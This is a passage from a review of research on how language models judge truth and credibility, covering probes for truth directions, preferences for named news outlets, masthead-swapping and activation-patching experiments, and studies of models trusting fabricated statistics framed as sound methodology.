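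In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested stranger changes to the text and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They added typos, put sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. Across ten models, true and false statements became harder to separate as the text became less predictable to the model. The team retrained its probes on the altered text, so the decline is not only due to testing probes on unfamiliar wording. But a typo in a name or a mistranslation can also remove information the model needs to judge the claim. The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest, because Mishra and colleagues' probes also did worst on the registers with the least predictable wording.

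### Is there one direction for truth?

A persona that controls truthfulness on every subject should leave a common signal across subjects. Several studies have tested for this signal, with conflicting results. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on MMLU than probes trained on MMLU itself. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), a direction learned from simple statements also worked on more complex sentences and open-domain facts, although the layer where it worked best changed.

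*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes transferred only between similar tasks, such as different sets of factual questions. It calls most pairs of probe directions nearly orthogonal because their cosine similarity was below 0.5. That threshold is loose, since random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine similarity close to 0.

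Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that models have both general and specialised truth directions. In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the datasets worked well on each of them, so a general direction exists, though probes trained on a single domain may miss it.

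The probe's transfer to fiction makes it less clear what "truth" means. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true only within a story, so a probe that groups it with facts about the world may be detecting agreement with a familiar body of text. A widely repeated falsehood could also agree with a familiar body of text.

Ying and colleagues also steered the smaller Llama 3.1 8B along these directions while it answered factual questions. Most of the specialised directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, but the general direction slightly reduced that preference. A persona spanning many subjects would seem to require the general direction. This direction can be decoded, but there is so far no good evidence that the model uses it to answer truthfully.

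## Credibility judgements that follow the name of the outlet

Credibility judgements are easier to test when a text carries its publisher's name, because researchers can change the name without changing the text. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on twelve models from six developers in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*. In the news task, a model read two articles that told the same story in different words, each under an outlet's name, and chose the one it judged to have higher journalistic standards. In the other tasks, it chose between research papers from different journals or conferences and between products from different online shops.

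For each source, Khan and colleagues computed

preference = times chosen / comparisons that included the source

The study compared every source with every other equally often and controlled for the order of the two items. A model that judged only the content would therefore choose each source about half the time.

### Preferences among familiar sources

Most of the models had clear preferences, which were strongest for news outlets. Larger models such as GPT-4.1 Mini and Phi-4 had stronger preferences than the smallest Llama and Qwen models. Where preferences were strong, the models ranked the sources in much the same order, perhaps because their developers train them on much of the same web text. Later training also matters, since two models built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama, one tuned by Meta and the other by the Chinese company DeepSeek, had clearly different preferences.

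The preferences depended on context. Models chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) 96% of the time for health papers but 19% of the time for computer vision papers. They chose the electronics retailer Best Buy 97% of the time for electronics and 51% of the time for groceries. Models could be representing what each source is good at, or they could be matching topics. A computer vision paper is unlikely to appear in NEJM, and a model could learn that without representing the journal's quality.

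Khan and colleagues then used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a site that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same news. Hiding or swapping the outlets' names changed which articles the models chose. Models that tended to avoid right-leaning articles often chose them when they carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference and sometimes strengthened the preference for left-leaning and centrist content.

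The study doesn't establish where the preferences come from. Khan and colleagues counted how often each outlet's name occurs near the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten training corpora, but the counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News had a high count and a low rank, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high ranks. But the counts include both praise and criticism without separating them, so the models could still have learned their preferences from what people write about outlets.

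### Agreement with experts

Different models can give an outlet similar credibility ratings that are wrong. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) gave models only a news site's domain name and asked for a rating between 0 and 1, or −1 if the model lacked information about the site. The updated version covers nine models and 7,523 sites.

Yang and Menczer compared the ratings by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the sites in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the average correlation was 0.79 between two models but only 0.50 between a model and human experts. The models' ratings evidently differed from the experts' in similar ways. Political bias partly explains this, because seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning outlets over right-leaning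 ones, compared with the experts. Telling a model that it was a Republican usually reversed the bias.

Larger models more often declined to rate an obscure site, and smaller models made more mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Yang and Menczer suspect that models summarise descriptions of outlets from their training data. If so, a model with no such description has little besides the name on which to base a rating.

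Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, found much closer agreement. Three models' ratings of 47 well-known US and German outlets correlated at 0.80 to 0.93 with the factuality ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check. But those ratings may have been in the models' training data, so the agreement may reflect memorisation rather than assessment. Explanations from one of the three models, GPT-OSS 120B, included 88 mentions of Media Bias/Fact Check.

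### Names of outlets that don't exist

A name can influence a model even when no such outlet exists. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of tables about invented people, buildings and events. The two tables disagreed on one fact, such as a date of birth, and each came from an invented source. The models had to choose an answer, and the team measured how far the sources moved that choice:

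source preference = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources)

A model might give answer A a probability of 50% without sources, and 70% when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports answer B. The source preference would then be 20 percentage points.

Eleven of the 13 models preferred government agencies and newspapers to named individuals and social media users. Because none of the sources had a track record, the models must have responded to the type of source that each name suggested. Differences in prose can't explain the preference either, because the information was presented in a table. But repeating the less credible source's version could reverse the preference, much as agreement among documents outweighed warnings in Slocum and colleagues' training experiments.

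These results contrast with those of *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, in which a source's reliability had almost no effect on its influence. One possible reason is that Schuster and colleagues asked about invented facts, so the models had no stored knowledge of them and little besides the source to help them choose.

### One article under eight mastheads

All of these studies measured the models' answers. *Brand-as-Memory*, by Chih-Ting Liao and Xin Cao, also traces the judgement through a model's activations. It uses vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and most of its experiments were on the 28-layer Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

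Liao and Cao wrote six neutral articles on subjects such as transport and public health, laid them out as news pages and changed the masthead, the strip at the top with the outlet's name. They showed the model a screenshot of each page and asked, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" The score was

credibility = z(Yes) − z(No)

Each z is the model's raw score for that word as the answer. The difference equals the logarithm of the odds of "Yes" over "No", so 0 means the two are equally likely. The table gives the average for each outlet, once with its name in plain lettering and once with its logo alone. On the Media Bias/Fact Check scale, lower numbers mean more factual reporting.

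| Outlet | Media Bias/Fact Check | Credibility from name | Credibility from logo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reuters | 0.0 | +5.80 | +6.00 |
| *The New York Times* | 1.4 | +6.32 | +4.76 |
| *The Guardian* | 1.8 | +4.42 | +4.63 |
| BBC | 2.1 | +3.91 | +5.92 |
| *The Sun* | 5.0 | −0.66 | −0.67 |
| *Daily Mirror* | 6.0 | +1.06 | +0.94 |
| *Daily Mail* | 7.1 | +1.48 | −0.12 |
| *National Enquirer* | 8.0 | −4.59 | −1.08 |

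The scores spanned 10.91 log-odds with outlет names and 7.08 with logos. With the name *The New York Times*, "Yes" was more than 500 times as likely as "No", while with the *National Enquirer*, "No" was nearly 100 times as likely as "Yes". Liao and Cao take the logo result as evidence of a visual route separate from the name, but some logos, including the BBC's, consist of letters that the model could read.

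The rank correlation with Media Bias/Fact Check was 0.88. For n outlets, with d the difference between an outlet's two ranks, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

The model's ranking differs from the experts' by one place for Reuters and *The New York Times*, and by two places for the *Daily Mail* and *The Sun*. The squared differences add up to 10, which gives a rank correlation of 1 − 60/504, or 0.88. With only eight outlets, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.26 to 1.00. A ranking with the right four outlets in the top half, but with each half ordered at random, would average 0.76, so the correlation mostly reflects the split between the top and bottom halves. Within the bottom half, the model put the *Daily Mail*, the *Daily Mirror* and *The Sun* in the reverse of the expert order. It also rated the *Daily Mail* as more credible than not, although Media Bias/Fact Check gives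 that paper a low rating.

The four higher-rated outlets always had a broadsheet layout and the other four a tabloid one, but layout probably explains little of the gap between the two groups. Under a generic masthead, the broadsheet layout scored only 0.76 higher than the tabloid one, whereas the *Daily Mail* and the *National Enquirer* differed by 6.07 with the same layout.

The size of the effect depends on the wording of the question. Across five wordings, the range varied from 3.30 to 10.92, and the main question produced the largest. When Liao and Cao asked about trust instead of credibility, the order of the outlets correlated at only 0.48 with the original order. The effect still carried over to Chinese and Spanish, and real screenshots from seven of the outlets' websites gave a range of 9.25.

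The range also tended to grow with model size. In the InternVL family it was 2.17 at 2 billion parameters, 4.62 at 8 billion and 12.89 at 14 billion. Liao and Cao note that raw scores aren't comparable between models, so this is weaker evidence than the choices in Khan and colleagues' study. Size also doesn't fully determine the range, since LLaVA-OneVision has 7 billion parameters, like the main Qwen model, but had a range of only 2.27.

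### From probe to patching

To find where the model represents credibility, Liao and Cao trained a linear probe to separate the four higher-rated outlets from the four lower-rated ones. The probe was perfectly accurate at every layer, including the first, where the model is unlikely to have retrieved anything about an outlet's reputation. They then ran Hewitt and Liang's control task, which gave the outlets arbitrary labels. Probes learned these labels with 64% accuracy on average, so a probe could evidently score well by memorising names.

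Memorising names can't be the whole explanation, though, because the original probe was also perfect on outlets left out of its training. Each of those outlets had the same layout as the rest of its group, so layout probably provided a second shortcut.

Liao and Cao replaced this probe with one that predicts the credibility score itself, and again tested it on outlets left out of training. Its accuracy rose sharply in the middle layers and peaked at layer 19, where it explained 79% of the variation in scores. Predicting each outlet's score from the average of the other three with the same layout would explain about 49%, so the second probe appears to detect more than layout.

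They then used activation patching to test what affects the answer. They copied the activation at the last token from a page with the *Daily Mail* masthead into the model's run on the same page with the *National Enquirer* masthead, one layer at a time. The effect of each copy is

transfer = (patched score − *Enquirer* score) / (*Mail* score − *Enquirer* score)

A transfer of 0 means the copy changed nothing, and 1 means the *Enquirer* page scored like the *Mail* page. Transfer was at most 0.01 through layer 16 and 0.05 at layer 18. It rose to 0.37 at layer 19, 0.54 at layer 20 and 0.85 at layer 21. With the average scores, a transfer of 0.85 moves the *Enquirer* from −4.59 to about +0.57, changing the answer from "No" to "Yes". In InternVL3-8B, the effect also began about two-thirds of the way through the network.

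These activations influence the answer, but patching only the last token can't establish Liao and Cao's conclusion that the model forms its credibility judgement in layers 19 to 21. The model could form the judgement earlier, at the position of the masthead, and then move it to the last token in those layers. Transfer also has to reach 1 by the final layer, because the model computes its answer from the last token's activation there. Patching the masthead's positions would help to distinguish forming the judgement from moving it.

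### Steering along a credibility feature

Liao and Cao also trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 20. One of its features was active for *The New York Times*, Reuters and the BBC, and another for the *National Enquirer*, *The Sun* and the *Daily Mirror*. Adding the second, low-credibility feature to pages from *The New York Times* lowered their score by 3.63. Adding the first, high-credibility feature to *National Enquirer* pages raised theirs by 1.62. Neither change reversed the answer.

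All five autoencoders, trained from different random starting points, contained similar features. The low-credibility direction kept 61% of its original effect on outlets that were not used to choose it, including the US broadcaster NPR and Al Jazeera, so the feature probably encodes more than the eight names. Steering with random directions of the same length would show how much of the drop comes from disturbing the model in general.

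### Outlet against evidence

If a model has learned that an outlet is usually right, it is reasonable to give the outlet's name some weight. But the name could outweigh signs that a particular article is poor. To test this, Liao and Cao wrote two versions of each article using the same facts. The well-sourced version named its sources and cited public records, while the "red-flag" version relied on anonymous sources and sensational language.

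| Average credibility | Well-sourced | Red-flag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Higher-rated outlets | +4.87 | +1.58 |
| Lower-rated outlets | −1.00 | −4.21 |

The outlet determined whether the score was positive or negative. Changing from a lower-rated to a higher-rated outlet raised the score by 5.83 on average, and changing from red-flag to well-sourced text raised it by 3.25. Liao and Cao call the ratio of the two effects the source-override index. Here it is 5.83/3.25, or 1.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.41 to 2.36.

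The model detected the difference in sourcing. When Liao and Cao asked it whether the article cited specific named sources, records or figures, its answers depended almost entirely on the text rather than the outlet.

But the main question asked whether this was a credible news *source*, not whether the article was well supported. *The New York Times* doesn't stop being a credible source because of one poor article, so an outlet's reputation is a sensible basis for the answer. The index also depends on the materials, since it would rise with a wider gap in reputation and fall with a larger difference in evidence. Both versions gave the same facts, so the "evidence" consisted of attribution and tone, and tone is part of surface style.

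The effect of instructions supports this reading. When Liao and Cao told the model to weigh only the evidence and ignore the outlet, the index fell from 1.79 to 0.05, and higher-rated outlets with red-flag text dropped from +1.58 to −6.67. The instruction shrank the gap between higher- and lower-rated outlets on red-flag text by 89%, while steering shrank it by 41%.

Khan and colleagues' instruction not to favour any source had no such effect. Their models were choosing among real articles that differed in many ways, and the instruction did not specify what to use instead of the source. Liao and Cao's instruction gave a criterion, and their articles differed clearly on it. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so trying both instructions on the same models would be a fairer comparison.

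### Author, layout and quoted experts

Liao and Cao repeated the conflict test on seven models with other cues, keeping a generic masthead. An index above 1 means the cue had more effect than the evidence.

| Cue | Comparison | Index in Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Lowest and highest of seven models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outlet | The four higher-rated and four lower-rated outlets | 1.79 | 0.44–3.44 |
| Web address | nytimes.com and infowars.com | 1.49 | 0.06–3.13 |
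| Layout | Broadsheet and social media page | 0.28 | 0.21–1.12 |
| Author | Bob Woodward and "a contributor" | 0.06 | 0.05–0.55 |
| Authority in the text | Named expert and anonymous source | 0.10 | 0.03–0.16 |

The masthead had a larger effect than the evidence in five of the seven models. The exceptions were LLaVA-OneVision and SmolVLM, which had the weakest response to outlets overall. Layout mattered more in some of the weaker models. Its effect reached 1.12 in the smallest InternVL model, although that result was not statistically significant. In the 14-billion-parameter InternVL model, the effect of layout fell to 0.21 while that of the web address rose to 3.13.

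Liao and Cao conclude that the effect is specific to the outlet's identity, because a model that responded to anything authoritative should also have responded to a famous reporter or a named expert. This is a useful control, but the comparisons were not equally strong. Infowars is notorious for conspiracy theories and scored −11.1 in another of the experiments, far below the *National Enquirer*, whereas "a contributor" is merely unknown. Comparing Woodward with a reporter known for fabricating stories would be a fairer test of whether authors matter. The wording of the question may also have favoured outlets, since people usually think of a "news source" as a publication.

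### What a name cannot show about unlabelled text

The masthead study is the strongest causal evidence so far that a model uses a representation of credibility. But every outlet carried the same articles, so any difference between the *Daily Mail* and the *National Enquirer* came from their names and logos and from what the model had already learned about them. The evidence is therefore about the reputation of named sources. The same features might stay inactive when the model reads a careless publisher's article with no name on it, but nobody has tested this.

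A model that relied on an outlet's name could also be misled when someone else used that name. It would trust the false article about zinc and malaria more if someone put NEJM's name on it.

In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) compared names with text more directly by asking five models to rank websites by authority, first from their domain names alone and then with a snippet of text from each site. They checked the rankings against PageRank, which scores a site by the links it receives from other well-linked sites. From names alone, the best correlation with PageRank was 0.75. When the models scored ten sites at once, adding text lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.63 in Qwen3-32B and from 0.66 to 0.27 in Llama 3 8B.

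Yao and colleagues infer that authority is distinct from textual style. Their other results suggest that, at least in part, putting ten snippets in one prompt may have made the task harder. When the models scored one site at a time, adding text left the Qwen3-32B result at 0.74 and lowered the Llama 3 8B result only from 0.64 to 0.61. Under either explanation, the text added almost nothing to the name. However, the test relies on PageRank, which measures prominence, and a popular site can be careless, so a model could recognise careless writing and get no credit for it.

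Homepages offer more text, but they usually include the name too. *Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), an early version of *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, reports results for 2,302 sites. Three models identified between 85% and 97% of the sites that the rating company NewsGuard considers unreliable, but GPT-4o mini also rated 33% of the reliable ones as unreliable. The models were especially likely to rate reliable sites as unreliable if the sites leaned right. When asked which words on the page had decided their ratings, the models often gave "deep state" or "natural cures" for unreliable sites and "local news" for reliable ones. These explanations may not reflect what produced the ratings, but if they do, the models relied heavily on subject matter and politics, as a classifier trained on outlet ratings might.

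It is also unclear how models learn an outlet's reputation. They may absorb other people's descriptions of it, as Yang and Menczer suggest, or they may learn from how well the outlet's own claims fit other documents, as Pythia did with random tags in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment. Researchers could separate these routes by inventing two newspapers. The training text would include articles from the first, with many claims that other documents contradict, but no descriptions of it. For the second, the text would include no articles, only descriptions of the newspaper as unreliable. If the model then treated new claims under the first newspaper's name as less credible, it would have learned from that newspaper's record. Removing the name from new articles would show whether the model could recognise the newspaper's unreliability from the text alone.

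## Fabricated statistics in the language of sound research

In an experiment from June 2026, models had to judge an invented analyst with a randomly chosen name, so they could learn little from reputation. The researchers varied how the analyst presented an estimate. Some versions described a sound method but reported statistics that were too good to be true. This tests whether models respond to style or substance more directly than the studies of outlets do.

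### Six versions of one estimate

Each model acted as an assistant in a workplace chat. Four sources gave conflicting estimates, and a team member asked the assistant for a single number. The number was the share of customers a company keeps (venture capital), sales per dollar of advertising (marketing) or the share of a county's residents who are infected (public health). The table shows how the analyst could present an estimate of 75% customer retention.

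| Version | What the analyst adds to the estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Bare claim | Only that it comes from a model of customer losses |
| Sound method | 18 months of sales data on 2,400 accounts, with a correction for comparing several customer groups |
| Sound method, valid statistics | The same method, with a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 78% |
| Sound method, impossible statistics | The same method, with an interval of 74.97% to 75.03% and a p-value of 0.0000001 |
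| Misapplied method | Technical terms for a procedure that does not suit the question |
| Misapplied method, statistics | The same terms, with an R² of 0.89 |

A reader can check the impossible interval. For a simple sample of 2,400 accounts, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400) = 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points. A margin of 0.03 points would require about 8 million accounts.

The flaws in the other subjects are harder to spot and less certain. The marketing analyst ran a test in 14 regions, which can be split into two groups of seven in 3,432 ways. A permutation test compares the result with every split, so its p-value can't be lower than 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. The analyst reported 0.00003, which is too low for a permutation test, but didn't mention using one. A standard normal-curve calculation from the analyst's confidence interval (3.1 to 5.3, around an estimate of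 4.2) would give a p-value even smaller than the one reported.

In public health, the researchers raised a correlation from 0.71 to 0.97. They calculate that measurement error limits it to about 0.75, but they also cite published correlations of up to 0.87. A value of 0.97 is therefore suspicious but not clearly impossible.

### Measuring the analyst's influence

The researchers measured influence with the Source Preference Index:

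index = (estimate − consensus) / (focal value − consensus)

The focal value is the analyst's estimate, and the consensus is the average of the other three. Suppose the analyst estimates 75%, a senior partner 45%, a bank 48% and a customer company 45%, so the consensus is 46%. If the model answers 70%, the index is (70 − 46)/(75 − 46), or 0.83. An index of 0 means the model gave the consensus value, and 1 means it gave the analyst's estimate.

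The index also depends on what the other sources say. If the partner says 85% instead, the consensus rises to 59.3%, and the same answer of 70% gives an index of only 0.68. The researchers therefore compare versions only when the same number of sources agree with the analyst.

They tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, GPT-5.4, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B. When no other source agreed with the analyst, a sound method with valid statistics raised the index by an average of 0.445 compared with a bare claim. The increase ranged from 0.24 in Qwen to 0.67 in OLMo. In Liao and Cao's image-reading models, naming an expert in the text had hardly any effect.

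Disclosing a source's conflict of interest changed the index by only 0.018 on average. Some of these disclosures described a source's record, for example that a disease surveillance network had missed the start of the previous wave by two weeks. The average combines disclosures about different sources, whose effects could have cancelled out, so the small change does not establish that the models were insensitive to reliability.

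### Valid and impossible statistics

The researchers estimate that impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones did. The figure is higher when calculated from their index values pooled over the three subjects. In the three Claude models and Qwen, the index for impossible statistics was within 0.03 of the index for valid ones, whether or not the models wrote out their reasoning first.

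Another of their measures shows a difference between subjects that pooling hides. For each source, they calculated how far the model's average answer moved when that source switched between its high and low estimates. The analyst's share of influence is the movement due to the analyst divided by the total movement for all four sources. These are the averages for the six models.

| Analyst's share of influence (%) | Venture capital | Marketing | Public health |
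| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average of the four sources | 19 | 22 | 33 |
| Bare claim | 23 | 39 | 37 |
| Misapplied method, with or without statistics | 30 | 39 | 48 |
| Sound method, no statistics | 42 | 64 | 65 |
| Sound method, valid statistics | 60 | 77 | 74 |
| Sound method, impossible statistics | 47 | 79 | 79 |

The researchers treat 25% as equal weighting, but the sources' high and low estimates are not equally far apart, so a model that averaged the four would produce the shares in the first row.

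In marketing and public health, the analyst had slightly more influence with impossible statistics than with valid ones. In venture capital, where the flaw is clearest, the impossible interval removed most of the influence that valid statistics had added to the method, so the models were at least somewhat sensitive to bad numbers. In the other two subjects, a model may have accepted the statistics because it did not detect the flaw or because it treated the evidence of a flaw as too weak.

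The models often chose the analyst even when asked to name the most credible source instead of giving an estimate. Attraction to the analyst's number, without trust in the analyst, can't explain these choices. In venture capital, Opus chose the analyst 98% of the time with valid statistics and 52% with impossible ones. In marketing, all six models chose the analyst essentially every time with either kind.

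### Flaws noticed and then ignored

When the researchers asked the models to review the analyst's claim on its own, most models caught the clearer flaws. Opus calculated that the venture capital interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7% and said the reported interval was roughly 50 times too narrow. The models also criticised every valid claim, so the researchers counted a flaw as caught only if the review identified the actual problem.

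In the group chat, a model sometimes noticed a flaw and followed the analyst anyway. In one answer, Opus described the interval as unrealistically precise, then called the analyst's estimate the most methodologically rigorous and answered 75%. Similarly, in *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), older models acting as peer reviewers often raised concerns about a fabricated paper's integrity and still gave it a score high enough for acceptance.

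Following the analyst isn't necessarily a mistake. An impossible interval doesn't make the 75% estimate wrong, and a careful reader might take the interval for a typing error and give the analyst as much weight as if the message had contained no statistics. A reader who suspected fabrication would give the analyst less. No model gave the analyst less weight in its venture capital estimates with impossible statistics than with none. But when the researchers asked about credibility directly, some models did treat the analyst as less credible because of the numbers. With a sound method and no statistics, Opus named the analyst as the most credible source 94% of the time and never as the least trusted. With impossible statistics, it named the analyst as most credible 52% of the time and least trusted 31% of the time. Haiku named the analyst as most credible more often with impossible statistics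 (76%) than without statistics (51%).

The researchers tried three warnings. One told the model to evaluate its sources critically, and another told it to check that the sources' statistics were consistent. The most detailed listed three checks, including whether an interval was too narrow for the sample size. All three made the models trust both good and bad statistics less, but did not make them better at telling the two apart.

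The researchers also tested OLMo 3 after successive stages of training. After the stage that used example answers, the index was 0.44 higher for a sound method than for a misapplied one. After the final stage, which rewarded correct answers to problems that a program can check, the difference was 0.61. The difference in the index between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06. Training on checkable problems may reward correct reasoning from given numbers without teaching the model to check the numbers themselves.

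### Probing for method and numeric validity

To see what the models represented, the researchers used a simple linear probe. It takes the average activation for one kind of text, subtracts the average for another, and scores new activations along the resulting direction:

w = mean(h | sound method) − mean(h | misapplied method)

score = w · h

They trained each probe on one subject and tested it on another, so that it could not succeed just by recognising a subject's vocabulary. Guessing would again give an AUROC of 0.5.

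| AUROC | Qwen3 32B | OLMo 3.1 32B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound or misapplied method, in the group chat | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Valid or impossible statistics, in the group chat | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Valid or impossible statistics, claim shown alone | 0.87 | 0.88 |

The method was decodable across subjects. Numeric validity was decodable when the claim appeared alone, but decoding it in the group chat stayed close to chance. A small neural-network probe did no better, scoring 0.53 to 0.55.

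The researchers tested whether simpler cues could explain the method result. The misapplied descriptions were shorter in tokens, but removing the direction associated with length lowered OLMo's score only from 0.92 to 0.79. Descriptions from different subjects shared at most 17% of their words. The density of technical terms could not explain the transfer either, because the sound descriptions had more jargon than the misapplied ones in public health but less in the other two subjects. A classifier using only this density scored 0.33 on average, worse than guessing.

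The evidence that numeric validity disappears in the group chat is weaker. Each subject had a different flaw (an interval, a p-value or a correlation), so a direction learned from one need not work on another. In OLMo, a probe trained and tested only on venture capital scored 0.995. It may have recognised the unusual digits instead of judging the interval, but the activations clearly contained information about the altered numbers. The researchers did not find a general signal for invalid statistics.

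### Tracing the effect through the network

The researchers also intervened on Qwen's activations. They added random noise to the tokens that presented the analyst's estimate, then restored the original activations at one layer and one part of the prompt at a time. They made Qwen give its estimate immediately, without written reasoning, and calculated the expected first digit of its answer, E, from the probabilities of the ten digits. Recovery is

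ρ = (E restored − E corrupted) / (E original − E corrupted)

If noise lowers the expected digit from 7.0 to 4.6 and restoring one layer brings it back to 6.4, recovery is 1.8/2.4, or 0.75.

Restoring the analyst's presentation had a large effect in the lower layers. Between about layers 46 and 52 of 64, the effect shifted to the last position in the prompt. Qwen therefore used information from the presentation to choose its estimate. The recovery curves for valid and impossible statistics were almost identical, as expected from Qwen's behaviour in marketing and public health.

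Another analysis measured how much each part of the network pushed the answer toward the analyst or the consensus. The feed-forward networks contributed four to eight times as much as the attention heads, and neither counteracted impossible statistics. This method measures only direct contributions to the answer, and the researchers acknowledge that indirect ones could partly compensate.

#### The role of consensus

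The presentation mattered most when the analyst disagreed with everyone else. When a majority supported the analyst, the presentation's causal importance and its effect on the estimate both fell almost to zero. The researchers conclude that consensus controls how much influence the presentation has, which would make a model easiest to mislead when a single source contradicts the rest. The same pattern appeared more weakly in OLMo.

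Arithmetic may explain some of this effect. If the partner says 85%, the bank 82% and the customer company 45%, the consensus is 70.7%. A model that switches from the consensus to the analyst's 75% moves by only 4.3 points, compared with 29 when all three sources disagree with the analyst. Both 70.7 and 75 also begin with 7, so looking at the first digit could miss the change entirely. The researchers warn against comparing the index across levels of consensus for a similar reason, and the warning seems to apply to the tracing too.

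Agreement among sources can sway models in other settings. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) tested models on cyberattack investigations in which some tools gave corrupted results. When a model followed a corrupted result, its explanation cited the number of agreeing tools 95% of the time.

### Whether models respond only to register

The researchers call their explanation a "methodology-register gate", meaning that text that sounds like competent analysis influences a model whether or not its numbers make sense. They suggest that models learn this from published writing, where analytical terms often indicate a good source and statistics are nearly always consistent. A model would then get plenty of practice at recognising analytical prose but almost none at rejecting impossible intervals. The researchers did not directly test whether models learn it this way.

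The misapplied methods don't fit a simple version of this account. Their language was just as technical as that of the sound methods, but they gained far less in the table of influence, and in marketing they gained nothing over a bare claim. The models must have responded to something more specific than technical language, possibly whether a method suits the question. The researchers accept that their probe may detect this kind of fit, and they label its signal "methodology-appropriateness" rather than validity.

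The sound descriptions also included more detail about the data, such as 18 months of sales records or wastewater samples from eight treatment plants. These details are relevant evidence, and a reader should trust an estimate based on 2,400 accounts more than one with no stated basis. It is therefore partly reasonable for a model to respond to a method description, even if it can't confirm the study took place.

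Jargon had a stronger effect on OLMo. When asked for the most credible public health source, it chose the analyst 2% of the time after a bare claim and 77% after a misapplied method with statistics. Models evidently differ in how much they rely on technical language.

The comparison between method and numbers was also uneven. The researchers replaced the whole description of the method to make it misapplied, but changed only two digits to make the public health statistic suspicious. A model could easily respond more to the larger edit even if it were equally sensitive to both kinds of flaw. The researchers defend the small numeric edit because it leaves everything else the same, which makes it a good test of the numbers but does not make the two effects comparable.

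A better reply comes from another probe, which detected whether a sound description included any statistics. Adding a statistic is also a small edit, and this probe scored 0.85 in OLMo, though only 0.63 in Qwen. Small edits can therefore leave a signal that transfers between subjects. A fairer comparison would make the method unsuitable by changing a word or two, such as replacing "2,400 accounts" with "2,400 employees" in a study of customer retention.

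The results of *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* (2026) are similarly ambiguous. Some internal features associated with higher judged quality responded to descriptions of rigorous methods, while others may reflect the vocabulary and writing conventions of particular research communities.

### Related results from 2026

Errors in professional documents can mislead models more than errors in casual ones. Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) describes a test in which 20 models accepted mistakes more often in realistic hospital discharge notes than in social media conversations. The notes and conversations differ much as the journal article and the forum post about zinc do, but the test did not isolate register because the claims differed too. HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren’t immune to medical misinformation* reports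 that the researchers inserted false recommendations into the hospital notes and took the other claims from online discussions.

In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), models challenged false statements more often when asked to verify them than when the statements appeared in an ordinary request for information. This gap was smaller in Qwen 3.5 than in the other models. Models also challenged a statement less when the prompt attributed it to a textbook rather than a friend.

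In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) offers a different explanation for missing checks, which is that models check less when they have something they can use. Madiraju added unsupported statements to school math problems that lacked information needed for an answer. Some statements were useless, such as a person's birthplace, while others supplied a usable number, such as a price. When the statement supplied a usable number, four models with 2 to 26 billion parameters were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to say that the problem could not be answered.

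This could explain why the models in the group chat rarely acted on impossible statistics, since the analyst always supplied a usable estimate, but not why they preferred a sound method to a bare claim, since both came with the same estimate. Madiraju also notes that his models weren't told to reject statements in the question, so accepting a price may have been ordinary cooperation with the user.

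Newer models respond to numerical evidence in at least one setting. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, showed models real biology results one at a time and asked for the probability that a hypothesis was true. On average, each model, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, raised its estimate after supporting results and lowered it after refuting ones.

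However, the changes were generally too large. Igoe and colleagues summarised them with a slope that equals 1 when changes are the right size and falls below 1 when a model overreacts. Without extra training or written reasoning, Qwen3-30B had a slope of 0.13, so its changes were about eight times as large as they should have been. Training it to give accurate probabilities raised the slope to 0.89. All the results given to the model were genuine, so the experiment did not test whether a model would reject an impossible one. The researchers who ran the group-chat experiment suggest that models may need training that includes invalid evidence and requires them to check it.
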